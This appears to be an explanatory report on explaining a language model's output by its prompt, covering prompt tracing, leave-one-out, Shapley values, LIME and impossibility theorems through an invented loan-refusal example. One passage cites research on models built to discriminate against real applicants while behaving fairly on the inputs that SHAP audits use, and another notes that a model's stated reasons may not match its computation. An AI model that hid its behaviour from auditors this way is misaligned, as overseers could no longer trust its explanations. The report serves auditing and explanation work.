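# Explaining a Language Model's Output by Its Prompt: Attribution, Tracing and Their Use in Credit and Customer Decisions

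## What it means to explain an output by its prompt

A large language model takes in text, called the prompt, and produces more text. Explaining an output by its prompt means finding the parts of the prompt that led to it, such as an instruction, a fact about a customer or a passage from a policy document. The approach matters most to firms that rent their models. A bank that uses a model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic cannot inspect it, yet the bank may have to tell a customer why it refused a loan, or show an auditor why it sent a certain message. Renting is normal, and Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025) note in *Managing explanations*, a Bank for International Settlements paper, that financial firms generally lack the money and computing power to develop their own language models.

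Two practices start from the prompt. In prompt impact analysis, an analyst changes or removes parts of the prompt and measures how the output changes. In prompt tracing, the firm's software records the prompt, the model version, the settings, any documents it looked up, the intermediate steps and the output, so that the case can be reconstructed later. Neither practice examines the model's internal workings, though either can be mistaken for an account of why the model answered as it did.

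### What a prompt contains

Someone typing into a chatbot sees mainly their own question, but in a business system that question may be the smallest part of the prompt. The system prompt, which contains the firm's standing instructions, comes before it, and the prompt also includes the customer's data, earlier messages and documents that the software has retrieved. Hsu, who ran the United States agency that oversees national banks, writes in *How Actionability Can Build Trust in Generative AI* that banks build systems that connect a model to document retrieval, guardrails (filters on what goes in and out) and external tools, rather than deploying the model alone. Software therefore assembles much of the prompt, and quite possibly no employee reads all of it before the model answers.

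The provider can also rearrange the text. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* describes an interface that lets software written for OpenAI's models run on Anthropic's. OpenAI allows standing instructions at any point in a conversation, but Anthropic's interface moves them to the top and combines them into one system prompt. If a firm logs only what it sent, its log may therefore show the text in a different order from the one the model received.

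An invented loan application will serve as the example from here on. A lender asks a model to return a decision, approve or decline, and to draft the letter to the applicant. That request never changes. The rest of the prompt has three parts:

- (A) The applicant's income fell by 15 per cent over the past year.
- (B) The applicant missed a loan payment last month.
- (C) Decline any applicant who has recently missed a payment.

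The model returns "decline" and a letter. Parts A and B are customer data, and C is the lender's rule, which would normally be in the system prompt. A human reader can see that B triggers C and that A is irrelevant. We don't know whether the model's decision depended on the same things, and most of the methods in this field are designed to find out.

Part A also shows that a complete list of the influential parts of a prompt can leave out part of the explanation. The prompt contains no instruction on how to weigh a fall in income. If Part A affects the decision, the model must be drawing on something it learned in training, perhaps an association between falling income and default. The AI governance framework of FINOS, a foundation for open-source software in finance, states more generally that a response mixes information from the prompt with information retained in the model, and that no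 reliable method restricts the response to information from the prompt.

### What a renting firm can see

A firm with black-box access to a language model can send prompts and read outputs, but it cannot see the model's weights (the billions of numbers that training adjusts) or its internal states (the intermediate values computed while it processes a prompt). In *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models*, Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025) describe how this limits an analyst who wants to know how the output depends on each token, the word or word fragment in which a model reads and writes. With full access, the analyst could compute gradients, which measure how much the output would shift for a tiny change in each input. Rauba and colleagues consider this infeasible with black-box access, so the analyst has to alter the prompt and observe how the output changes.

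Before a model writes each token, it assigns a probability to every candidate, and some services return some of these probabilities as log probabilities (their logarithms) along with the text. *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025) presented this feature for Google's Gemini models, where developers could see scores for the chosen token and its closest alternatives. For the loan prompt, such scores could show whether "decline" was nearly certain or barely ahead of "approve". They measure how strongly the model favoured a word but don't show why, so Dong oversold the feature by describing it as insight into the model's reasoning.

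Access to log probabilities has been shrinking. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, a thread on Google's developer forum, J_Kvt asked why the newer models returned no log probabilities and was told that this was intended for the whole 3.x series. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove log probabilities from their requests unless they turn the model's reasoning off, which is possible with GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna but not with GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK 相容性*, the Chinese edition of its compatibility guide, lists requests for log probabilities as ignored. An attribution method that needs these numbers may work well in a research paper but be unusable on the model a bank rents.

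### Why the same prompt can give different outputs

A model usually draws the next token at random from the likely candidates, according to their probabilities, rather than always choosing the most likely one. As Pérez-Cruz and colleagues explain, the same input can therefore produce different outputs. One early draw can change the rest of a letter. With the loan prompt, the decision might be "decline" on every run while the wording of the letter changes. In a less clear-cut case, the decision itself could change.

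Developers have traditionally reduced this randomness with a setting called temperature. Lowering it makes the draw favour the most likely token more strongly. Providers are also removing this control. OpenAI's guide bars the temperature setting along with log probabilities, and Anthropic reports that Claude 4.7 and later models reject any value below 1. Some services accept a seed, a number that fixes the starting point of the random draws. But OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, a draft standard for what software should log about each call to a model, describes requests with the same seed only as "more likely to return same result".

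The model can also change. A firm may call it by an alias, a general name that the provider routes to a specific model. For example, OpenAI routes "gpt-5.6" to gpt-5.6-sol. The provider can also withdraw a model. OpenAI publishes shutdown dates for older models, and after those dates nobody outside the company can rerun a disputed case on the model that decided it.

Because a model's outputs are sampled at random, a single comparison proves little in impact analysis. If an analyst deletes part A of the prompt and the decision flips, either the deletion or the random sampling may have caused the change. The analyst has to run both versions many times and check whether outputs differ more between the two versions than between repeated runs of the same version.

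### Impact, record and computation

"Why did the model refuse this loan?" can mean at least three things: which parts of the prompt changed the output, what the model received and returned, or what it computed in between.

Impact analysis examines how the prompt affects the output. If the refusals stop when the analyst deletes part B but continue when the analyst deletes part A, then the decision depended on the missed payment and not on the income. This is useful causal evidence because the analyst intervened and saw the result, but it applies only to a particular output. Part A might have no effect on the decision and still shape the letter, which could dwell on the applicant's reduced income. The analyst therefore has to say whether the explanation is of the decision or the letter.

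The effect of one part of a prompt can also depend on another. The rule in C applies only if a payment has been missed, and B might matter much less if the lender had no rule. In *JoPA*, Chang, Cao and colleagues criticize early attempts to explain whole generated texts because they often scored each part of the prompt independently and so missed these combined effects. There is more than one defensible mathematical way to divide the combined effect between B and C.

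A trace of the loan decision would contain the three parts, the fixed request, the name of the model and the refusal letter. It would establish that the lender's software gave the model an entry for a missed payment, and an auditor could check that entry against the customer's account. It could not show which part mattered, because the log would look the same whether the decision rested on A, B or both. A good trace lets somebody reconstruct what happened and resubmit the same prompt, but it doesn't guarantee the same answer, because outputs can depend on random draws and models are sometimes withdrawn. MLflow's *LLM Tracing and AI Tracing*, the documentation of a widely used logging tool, therefore goes too far when it says that tracing makes "every execution reproducible".

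Neither practice can determine how the model computed its output. One model might arrive at "decline" by matching the missed payment in B to the condition in C and applying the rule. Another might respond to a crude pattern, such as the word "missed" occurring twice in the prompt, once in B and once in C. The two models could behave identically whichever combination of A, B and C is deleted. Other edits, such as changing the missed payment to one from ten years ago, might distinguish them, but some other pair of mechanisms would always fit the edits tried so far.

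Researchers use mechanistic interpretability, the study of a model's internal states, to explain the computation itself. *Beyond the Black Box* (Tatsat and Shater, 2025), by two quantitative analysts at Barclays, applies it to financial uses such as sentiment analysis and bias detection. The analyst must be able to read the model's internal states, which rules out most rented models.

Some evidence suggests that a model can arrive at the same output in a different way after its prompt changes. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* examines 50 open-source models for interactions, which are nonlinear relationships among several pieces of the input. Slight changes to a prompt could severely disturb these interactions even when the output stayed the same. So when a decision stays the same after an edit, that is good evidence about the decision but weaker evidence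 about how the model reached it.

Debevoise's *AI Explainability Explained* (2025), a law firm's commentary, draws similar distinctions between kinds of explanation. Process and data explainability cover the steps and information behind a decision, which is roughly what a trace records. Rationale explainability identifies the factors that weighed most, which impact analysis is meant to estimate. Model explainability covers the model's inner mechanism. Debevoise argues that a refused mortgage applicant is owed the rationale but not the mechanism, because a human loan officer could not report exactly how she weighed each factor either. The comparison is fair up to a point, but a firm can test a model on a thousand edited copies of one application, which it could never do with a loan officer, so it has less excuse for not knowing what its decisions depend on.

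### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation is faithful to the extent that it matches what produced the output, and plausible to the extent that it convinces a reader. It can easily have one property without the other. Suppose the letter in the loan case says, "We declined your application because your income has fallen." Most people would accept that, since lenders care about income. Suppose also that repeated tests still produce refusals when part A is removed, but produce approvals when part B is removed. The letter is then plausible but unfaithful, even though the lender's rule fully justified the refusal.

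Conversely, a table of scores for every token in the prompt might track the model's behaviour closely but mean nothing to the applicant.

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues list both failings as known limits of explanation techniques: an explanation may misrepresent the model's actual decision, and a misleading one can look convincing. They add that there is no universally accepted measure of correctness. Deleting parts of the prompt, as in the example, tests whether the output depends on the stated factor, but it cannot show that the whole explanation is correct, for the reasons already given about computation.

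A model's stated reasons for an output need particular care, because a language model is very good at producing plausible text. Debevoise advises that a model asked why it gave an output will almost certainly answer inaccurately. The firm's commentary cannot support so strong a claim, and researchers have since tested the question directly. Hsu makes the more cautious claim that written-out reasoning may not reflect the underlying computation. In the loan case, the refusal letter is itself a set of stated reasons, so the lender would be unwise to treat it as evidence that those reasons are accurate.

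### How people use the names

"Prompt impact analysis" and "prompt tracing" are practitioners' terms, and the research literature mostly uses others. Papers use "prompt attribution", "input attribution" or "context attribution" for methods that score each piece of the text by its contribution to the output. *PromptExp* (2024) uses "prompt explanation" and produces scores for tokens, words, sentences or whole components. The closest research wording to "impact" comes from Lauziere, Daugherty and Kushner (2026), who fit regression models that relate portions of a prompt to how well a model performs.

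Attribution can be confused with prompt sensitivity analysis, which the Alan Turing Institute's *Prompt Sensitivity Analysis* defines as rewording a prompt while keeping its meaning and checking whether the output remains stable. Rewriting B as "last month's loan payment did not arrive" is a sensitivity test, and a changed decision would be a fault. Deleting B is an attribution test, and the lender should hope the decision changes. Both tests cover only the variations somebody thought to try, a weakness the institute points out in sensitivity analysis.

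"Tracing" comes from software engineering, where it means logging. Langfuse, which sells a tracing tool, describes a trace as the complete life cycle of a request, including model calls, retrieval steps and tool use. Other writers use "tracing" to mean following a computation through the model step by step, which cannot be done from a log of prompts. "Explainability" also has no settled meaning. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues use it for why a model produced an output and "interpretability" for the model's inner workings, but they acknowledge that the United States standards institute NIST uses the two terms nearly the other way round.

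### Who wants an explanation, and what for

The borrower wants an explanation she can act on, because she may need to correct an error, contest the refusal or improve her chances next time. If the missed payment in B belongs to somebody else's account, a letter that gives her income as the reason will lead her to fix the wrong thing. An explanation of her own case, called a local explanation, serves her best. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest that lay readers may do better with a counterfactual, such as being told that a mortgage would have been approved with 15 per cent less debt. In some countries, refused borrowers also have a legal right to reasons.

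The internal validator is a bank employee who tests models independently of the people who built them. She has little interest in a single refusal and wants a global explanation, which describes how the system behaves across many applications. She wants to know whether it applies rule C every time, and whether a fall in income ever changes the decision in a case that the lender's policy leaves open. She would run impact analysis on a large sample, and she might halt the system if the results contradicted the policy.

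An auditor later checks whether the bank followed its own procedures. He picks a batch of refusals and pulls the trace for each one to confirm that the prompt contained the rule in force that day, that B matched the customer's file and that the approved model gave the answer. A complete log helps him much more than attribution scores do, and if the model version is missing, he may be unable to finish the check.

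The supervisor, the public authority that oversees the bank, has to judge whether the bank controls the system and hold the bank responsible when something goes wrong. It would rarely examine individual loans. It would read the validator's tests and the auditor's findings, and ask how the bank knows that the reasons in its refusal letters are the ones that produced the refusals.

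## How the contribution of each part is calculated, and what can be proved about it

To score the parts of a prompt, an analyst first needs a number for what the model does when some of them are missing. For the loan prompt the obvious number is the probability of "decline". Let v(S) stand for that probability when the prompt contains the fixed request and only the parts in the set S. Researchers call v the value function. Parts A (the fall in income), B (the missed payment) and C (the rule against recent missed payments) allow eight combinations, and these invented probabilities will serve throughout:

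| Parts present | Probability of "decline" |
|---|---|
| none | 0.10 |
| A | 0.20 |
| B | 0.30 |
| C | 0.10 |
| A and B | 0.45 |
| A and C | 0.25 |
| B and C | 0.90 |
| A, B and C | 0.92 |

The rule alone leaves the probability at 0.10, because there is no missed payment for it to apply to. The missed payment alone raises it to 0.30, so the model treats a missed payment as a bad sign even without instructions. Together they raise it to 0.90. The whole prompt raises the probability from 0.10 to 0.92, a change of 0.82, and the methods below divide that change among the parts differently.

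### Removing one part at a time

The simplest method deletes one part, keeps the others and records the drop. The leave-one-out score of part i is

v(all parts) − v(all parts except i)

For the loan prompt:

- A: 0.92 − 0.90 = 0.02
- B: 0.92 − 0.25 = 0.67
- C: 0.92 − 0.45 = 0.47

Each score is how much the probability of refusal would have fallen if the lender had deleted that part of the prompt. For the lender's rule, that is 0.47. But the scores add up to 1.16, which is more than the 0.82 to be explained.

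The excess comes mostly from B and C working together. Starting from the bare request, B alone adds 0.20 and C alone adds nothing, yet the pair adds 0.80. The missing 0.60 is the interaction between them:

v(BC) − v(B) − v(C) + v(none) = 0.90 − 0.30 − 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.60

Deleting either B or C removes their interaction, so leave-one-out counts it twice. Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025) give a minimal example in *llmSHAP*, in which two parts produce 0 separately and 1 together. Each part scores 1, so the scores total 2 for an output of 1.

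Each score is still correct for what it measures, and there is no need to add the scores together. They become misleading when a lender presents them as shares of a decision.

C is also the lender's rule, not a fact about the borrower. A validator would welcome its score of 0.47, since that is evidence that the model applies the policy. But the applicant can't correct the rule or improve on it, so a refusal letter that gave "our policy" as the second most important reason would be of little use to her.

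### Averaging over every order

The Shapley value comes from cooperative game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 as a way to divide a group's winnings among its players. Here the parts of the prompt are the players. The analyst starts with none of them, adds them one by one in some order, and credits each part with the change that occurs when it enters. She repeats this for every possible order and takes the average. Three parts have six orders:

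| Order of entry | Change when A enters | Change when B enters | Change when C enters |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.47 |
| A, C, B | 0.10 | 0.67 | 0.05 |
| B, A, C | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.47 |
| B, C, A | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| C, A, B | 0.15 | 0.67 | 0.00 |
| C, B, A | 0.02 | 0.80 | 0.00 |
| Sum | 0.54 | 2.79 | 1.59 |
| Average | 0.09 | 0.465 | 0.265 |

In the first row, for example, A raises the probability from 0.10 to 0.20, B raises it to 0.45, and C raises it to 0.92. Every row adds up to 0.82, so the averages do too.

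The usual formula gives the same result without listing the orders. For n parts, the Shapley value of part i is

Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of parts in S. The fraction with the factorials is the share of orders in which exactly the parts in S come before i. For A, the empty set and the set BC each have a weight of 1/3, and B and C alone each have 1/6. The calculation is 0.10/3 + 0.15/6 + 0.15/6 + 0.02/3 = 0.09.

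The interaction of 0.60 between B and C now counts once, with half going to each, because B enters after C in half of the orders. This equal split is a convention. One could reasonably object that the lender's rule was in force before this applicant applied, so only the orders that begin with C make sense. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, discuss a variant of this kind, which keeps only orders that respect what is known about causes. Averaging only the orders that begin with C, which are the last two rows of the table, gives A 0.085, B 0.735 and C 0. The missed payment's share of the total rises from a little over half to nearly 90 per cent, although the model hasn't changed. This version seems better for a letter to the applicant, since it holds the policy fixed and measures what mattered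 about her. A validator who wants to know whether the rule works would put C back among the parts.

### The conditions behind the formula

The case for the Shapley value rests on a uniqueness theorem. Chen and Guo (2026), in *Shapley in Context*, a study of language models that read financial text, state its four conditions, which the literature calls axioms:

- Completeness, also called efficiency: the scores add up to the whole change, here 0.82.
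- Symmetry: two parts that always make the same difference get the same score.
- Dummy: a part that never makes any difference scores zero.
- Linearity: if one value function is the sum of two others, its scores are the sums of theirs.

To explain why a model put a text in one category and not another, Chen and Guo subtract the second category's scores from the first's. Linearity guarantees that the results equal the scores for the difference between the two categories' probabilities.

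Only the Shapley value satisfies all four conditions. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) applied the idea to machine learning under the name SHAP and gave a similar uniqueness result for methods that explain a prediction as a sum of scores. Anyone who accepts the conditions must therefore accept the formula, but a lender may reasonably question them. Naudot and colleagues show that leave-one-out satisfies symmetry and the dummy condition, and that completeness is the only condition they examine that it fails. Completeness is natural when people divide a fixed sum of money, but a refused borrower has no obvious need for reasons whose scores add up to 0.82.

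Chen and Guo also prove that if a part never lowers the output, whatever the rest of the text contains, its Shapley value cannot be negative. They illustrate this with FinBERT, a small language model that rates the tone of financial text from −1 to 1. It scored a sentence about "strong earnings for this quarter" at 0.94 and a neutral version at −0.04. Of the 0.98 difference, "strong" accounted for 0.95, "earnings" for 0.05 and the time period for −0.02. In the loan case, A raises the probability of refusal in every combination, so its score had to be positive. A part with a positive score may still lower the output in some combinations, because the score is an average.

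### When the same fact appears twice

Business prompts often contain the same fact more than once, because software assembles them from several sources. Suppose the missed payment appears in both the applicant's account history and a credit report, and either mention alone has the same effect as both. Deleting one mention then leaves the probability at 0.92, while deleting both lowers it to 0.25.

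The leave-one-out score of each copy is 0.92 − 0.92 = 0. Anyone who ranks the parts by score would conclude that the missed payment had no effect on the refusal and that the fall in income, with a score of 0.02, mattered more.

For the Shapley value there are now four parts and 24 orders. A copy makes a difference only if it enters before the other copy, so four sets contribute to its score:

- with neither A nor C present: 1/4 × 0.20 = 0.050
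- with A present: 1/12 × 0.25 = 0.021
- with C present: 1/12 × 0.80 = 0.067
- with A and C present: 1/12 × 0.67 = 0.056

The total is 0.193 for each copy. The same procedure for the other parts gives this comparison:

| Part | Leave-one-out, one copy | Leave-one-out, two copies | Shapley, one copy | Shapley, two copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (income) | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.083 |
| B (missed payment) | 0.67 | 0 and 0 | 0.465 | 0.193 and 0.193 |
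| C (rule) | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.265 | 0.350 |
| Total | 1.16 | 0.49 | 0.82 | 0.82 |

The Shapley value handles the duplicates better, since neither copy drops to zero. But a reader who sees 0.193 can't tell that deleting the part would change nothing. *Quantifying Model Uniqueness in Heterogeneous AI Ecosystems* (2026) proves that when two contributors are identical and either is enough alone, each gets a Shapley value of 1/2, even though it is redundant.

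The other, less obvious defect is that duplication shifts credit to the rule. The two copies together score 0.387, down from 0.465, while the rule rises from 0.265 to 0.350 and now ranks first. With two copies, at least one is more likely to enter before C, so C more often completes the pair and is credited with the large jump. Kumar and colleagues show algebraically that, in general, a duplicate changes the scores of the original and of the other features, even when the model behaves identically. They point out that two fairness audits of the same model could reach different figures because one listed a perfectly correlated feature separately.

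Two parts of a prompt can overlap in meaning without sharing any words. *XPROMPT* (Chang, Cao and colleagues, 2024) gives the example "Write a story about the doctor and his patient". If the analyst deletes either "doctor" or "patient", the model can infer it from the other, so both words score low and leave-one-out ranks "his" as the most important word. The same problem occurs when the parts are software agents that work together. In one case in *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), leave-one-out gave three agents scores of 0, 8 and 0, while their reference scores were 3, 11 and 0.

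Chang and colleagues address this by removing several parts together and looking for the set of a given size whose removal changes the output most. On the loan prompt with its duplicate, removing one copy and the rule lowers the probability by 0.47, but removing both copies lowers it by 0.67, more than any other pair, so the search finds the missed payment. But the analyst has to decide how many parts to remove at once, and a search over pairs would not find a fact that appears in three documents.

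### What exact scores cost

Leave-one-out needs n + 1 values for n parts. Exact Shapley values need all 2ⁿ combinations, which is feasible when the prompt is divided into a few large parts. *More Is Not Always Better* (2026) computes exact scores for five components of an agent's instructions from all 32 combinations. Twenty parts have 1,048,576 combinations, and a prompt of a few hundred words has too many to compute if each word is a part.

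The standard shortcut is to draw some of the orders at random. The estimate is unbiased, meaning it is right on average, but it can be well off when few orders are drawn. If the analyst of the loan prompt drew only the orders A, B, C and C, B, A, she would get 0.06, 0.525 and 0.235 instead of 0.09, 0.465 and 0.265. These still add up to 0.82, so she could not detect the error by checking the total. Sampling can also still require many model calls. *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues, 2025) puts the number at about 440 per loan application.

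Naudot and colleagues also consider a sliding window, which calculates Shapley values among only a few neighbouring parts at a time and leaves the rest of the prompt in place. The computation required grows roughly in proportion to the length of the prompt, but they prove that the method satisfies neither completeness nor symmetry. It would also handle the loan prompt's duplicates poorly if the two documents were far apart, because no window would contain both copies.

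If a rented model returns no probabilities, the analyst has to estimate each v(S) by counting how often repeated runs produce "decline". With 100 runs of the full prompt and 100 without A, the standard error of the difference is about 0.04, twice A's score of 0.02. She would need around 1,600 runs of each to reduce the standard error to half the score. The effect of B, at 0.67, would be clear after a few dozen. Readers therefore have reason to doubt small scores from such a model unless the analyst reports the number of runs.

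Randomness in the model's output can also break the guarantee that Shapley scores add up to the total. In the calculation, the result for the same combination of prompt parts is added in some differences and subtracted in others, and the guarantee holds only because these terms cancel. Naudot and colleagues show that they may not cancel if the model produces a fresh output each time. Storing one result per combination and reusing it restores the guarantee and saves calls, but hides how much the model's output varies. Averaging many runs for each combination before storing the result seems the better compromise, though it requires more calls.

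### Fitting a simple model in place of the real one

A surrogate model takes another route to the scores. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced the best-known version, LIME. The analyst creates many variants of one input, collects the real model's outputs and fits a simple formula that imitates those outputs near the original. For the loan prompt the formula could be

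g(S) = w₀ + w(A) + w(B) + w(C)

where each w after the first counts only if that part is in S. The analyst chooses the numbers that minimise

Σ π(S) × [ v(S) − g(S) ]²

where π(S) is a weight, larger for variants closer to the original prompt. With many parts she also adds a penalty for complexity, so that most coefficients become zero and the explanation stays short. The remaining coefficients are the scores.

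If all eight loan prompts have equal weight, the coefficients are 0.105 for A, 0.48 for B and 0.28 for C, with w₀ at −0.03. The surrogate fits only moderately well. It predicts 0.73 for B and C together, where the real figure is 0.90, because a sum of separate effects cannot represent the interaction. For the empty prompt it predicts −0.03, which is impossible for a probability. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, describes two ways to fix this. The analyst can fit the surrogate to log-odds, a rescaling of probability that has no upper or lower limit, or transform the surrogate's output so that it stays between 0 and 1. Both make the coefficients harder to interpret, because a coefficient of 0.28 no longer means a change of 0.28 in the probability.

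The choice of weights matters at least as much. If nearly all the weight falls on the full prompt and the three prompts with one part missing, the coefficients become 0.02, 0.67 and 0.47, which are the leave-one-out scores. Lundberg and Lee found a weighting that yields the Shapley values, and the method that uses it is called Kernel SHAP. With three parts, it forces the surrogate to match the model's output exactly on the empty and full prompts and weights the other six equally, giving coefficients of 0.09, 0.465 and 0.265. Leave-one-out, LIME and Shapley therefore differ mainly in which incomplete prompts they count and how heavily, so readers of LIME scores need to know the weighting used.

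The analyst can try all eight combinations. When a prompt has more parts, LIME samples the combinations, and *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) identifies that sampling as a source of uncertainty in the explanation. Running LIME again with a new sample is an easy check, and if the top reason changes, the lender shouldn't print that reason in a letter.

### Choices that change the scores

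All these formulas take v and the list of parts as given, but the analyst chose both.

Dividing the prompt differently changes the result even when there are no duplicates. If the analyst treats B and C as a single part, its Shapley value is 0.76 (the average of 0.80 and 0.72), compared with a total of 0.73 when they are separate. The income part drops from 0.09 to 0.06. Very small parts can also be hard to interpret. Miglani, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models*, point out that changing "Palm" in "Palm Coast" produces a city that doesn't exist, and that a model's vocabulary may split "spending" into "sp" and "ending", so that a score for each token means little. They recommend choosing units that make sense to a reader and grouping closely related ones, such as a city and its state. A lender would probably do best to use whole facts and whole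 rules as parts, with every mention of the same fact in one group. This grouping also deals with the duplicate missed payment, provided somebody notices the duplicate.

The score of a part also depends on what replaces it, even if that is only a gap. Deleting B removes any mention of last month's payment from the prompt, without implying that the applicant paid. This lowers the probability of refusal to 0.25 and gives B a score of 0.67. If the analyst instead replaces B with "The applicant made last month's payment on time" and the probability falls to 0.08, the score of B is 0.84. The applicant cares about the second score because it shows the effect of paying on time, while deletion shows only what would have happened had the lender not known about the payment.

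Miglani and colleagues favour replacements that keep the text natural, such as one real city for another, or a random draw from common first names. Kumar and colleagues warn that replacing some features independently of the rest can produce cases unlike anything in the model's training data, so the scores then depend on how the model behaves on unrealistic inputs. They cite work in which researchers built models that discriminated against real applicants but behaved fairly on the unrealistic inputs that Kernel SHAP uses, so the explanations did not show the discrimination. This is less of a problem for language models, which handle gaps in a text better than most models handle impossible numbers, but a credit file without any income or payment history is still an unusual input.

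The analyst can avoid such oddities by drawing replacements that fit the parts she leaves in. But Kumar and colleagues show that a feature the model ignores can then get a score because it carries information about one the model uses. For example, a postcode might score highly only because it correlates with income. Some auditors would want to know about such a proxy, but it would be false to tell the applicant that her postcode affected the decision.

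Finally, the analyst needs a number to represent the output. Unlike a decision, a letter has no natural one. If the service supplies log probabilities, the analyst can add them up over every token of the original letter and measure how much less likely the letter becomes when part of the prompt is removed. But effects on different parts of the letter can cancel out in the total. Miglani and colleagues asked a model to complete a sentence about the interests of Dave, a lawyer in Palm Coast, and scored the completion "playing golf, hiking, and cooking". The name of the city raised the score for golf by 1.08 and lowered the scores for hiking by 0.88 and cooking by 0.27. The total is −0.07, which wrongly suggests that the city had almost no effect.

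Without log probabilities, the analyst can compare the texts. Naudot and colleagues convert each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compute the cosine similarity of the two lists, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. This works on any model, but a polite refusal and a polite approval have much the same subject and vocabulary, so the similarity could be high even when the decision has changed. For the loan case, it would be safer to score the decision by its probability and use similarity only for the wording of the letter.

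The size of a contribution also depends on whether it is measured in probability or log-odds. A rise from 0.45 to 0.55 and a rise from 0.90 to 0.99 are about the same size in probability, but the second is about six times as large in log-odds.

### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Even if the analyst has made all these choices sensibly and calculated exact scores, using those scores to predict how the model would respond to a change in the application can be no better than guessing. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) prove this for a large family of methods in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*.

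The theorem covers any method that satisfies completeness and linearity. This includes SHAP and Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's gradients on a path from a reference input to the actual one. The theorem assumes that the model belongs to a moderately rich class, meaning one that contains functions that bend in different ways in different places. Neural networks easily meet this condition. The theorem also assumes that the reference inputs, which stand in for missing features, do not all lie close to the case in question.

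A model with a single input shows why the theorem holds. Suppose the model reads only an applicant's income, £30,000, and refuses her with probability 0.60, while its average refusal probability over the reference incomes is 0.40. Completeness requires the score for income to be 0.60 − 0.40 = 0.20. The applicant wants to know whether earning £1,000 more would help. The extra income could lower the probability to 0.55 in one model and raise it to 0.65 in another, whose curve dips somewhere far from £30,000 so that the average stays at 0.40. Both models give income a score of 0.20, so nobody can tell from the score alone which model produced it. The construction is harder with many inputs and relies on linearity, but the idea is the same. A change to the model far from the case can cancel the effect that any behaviour close to the case has on the scores.

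Bilodeau and colleagues state the conclusion in terms of a test that uses the scores to answer a yes-or-no question about the model, such as whether a small rise in income would reduce refusals. In the worst case, the test's rates of correct yeses and correct noes add up to no more than 1, which is no better than tossing a coin.

The theorem needs inputs that vary continuously or take more than a few values, so it applies to income but not directly to parts of a prompt that are either present or absent. The same kind of failure is easy to construct there, however. Let part D be a note that the applicant disputes an entry in her payment record, and consider two invented models:

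| Parts present | Probability of "decline", model 1 | Probability of "decline", model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| D (dispute) | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| B (missed payment) | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| B and D | 0.60 | 0.60 |

In both models the Shapley value is 0.50 for the missed payment and 0 for the dispute. The dispute has no effect on model 2's output. In model 1 it raises the chance of refusal by 0.30 if there is no missed payment and lowers it by 0.30 if there is one, so the average is zero. An applicant with a missed payment who learned that her dispute had made no difference might withdraw it, and under model 1 her chance of refusal would rise from 0.60 to 0.90. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that a worse case is possible, in which a relevant feature has a value of zero while an irrelevant one has a positive value. These are exact values, so more sampling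 wouldn't correct the problem.

The theorems show that the scores cannot rule out such behaviour, but not how often it occurs in real models. Under Chen and Guo's guarantee, however, the sign of a score is reliable when a part always pushes the output in one direction, as many credit factors probably do. A lender can confirm that a factor does so only by running the model on the relevant combinations, and those runs already show directly what each change does.

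*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), a preprint, argues that when features carry overlapping information, no ranking can include every feature, stay the same across equally good models and be faithful to each of those models. Software has checked its four-line core proof, so the remaining doubt is how well its premises fit a particular case. They may fit quite well for a bank that rents its model. When the provider replaces one version with another that performs equally well, income and missed payments could swap places in the ranking even though the bank's policy and customers are the same.

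A lender can still learn the effect of one change that it specifies in advance. Bilodeau and colleagues show that repeatedly evaluating the model can answer a concrete question, and that this simple approach can outperform more elaborate attribution methods. Leave-one-out is a test of this kind, so it distinguishes the two models in the last table. Deleting the dispute changes the probability by 0.30 in model 1 and not at all in model 2. To find out whether the applicant would have been refused if she had paid on time, the lender can replace B with a statement that she did, keep A and C, and run both versions a few hundred times. It has to make the change in every document that mentions the payment.

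## Methods for closed models and how they performed in tests

The lender could test that change because it already suspected the missed payment. But a real prompt may hold pages of customer history and policy, and the lender may not know which sentence to test. Attribution methods make many changes to the prompt and rank its parts by their effect on the output. Some need only the text that the model returns. Others need probabilities or gradients, which many commercial services don't provide, but tests of these methods still show what would be possible with better access.

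### Masking words and sampling new answers

An early text-only method scores the individual words of a system prompt. In *Word Importance Explains How Prompts Affect Language Model Outputs* (2024), Hackmann, Mahmoudian and colleagues first collect the model's answers to sample user messages under the full system prompt. They then replace one word with an underscore, so that "Answer concisely and always suggest using Python" becomes "_ concisely and always suggest using Python", and collect new answers to the same messages. They repeat this for every word. The analyst chooses what to measure in the answers, and a word's importance is how much that measure changes when the word is masked.

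The lender could measure the share of sample applications that the model refuses. The scores would describe the system prompt's effect across all those applications, so they would be more useful to the internal validator than to the borrower. Scoring a 300-word prompt on 20 applications, with 10 answers to each, would take 60,200 calls.

When a word's importance is measured by replacing it with an underscore, the result can include a little of the underscore's own effect. Lauziere, Daugherty and Kushner (2026), in *A Regression Framework for Understanding Prompt Component Impact on LLM Performance*, added an underscore to prompts that contained a sum. It had no discernible effect on Mistral-7B, but it lowered their score for GPT-OSS-20B by about 7 per cent of the baseline.

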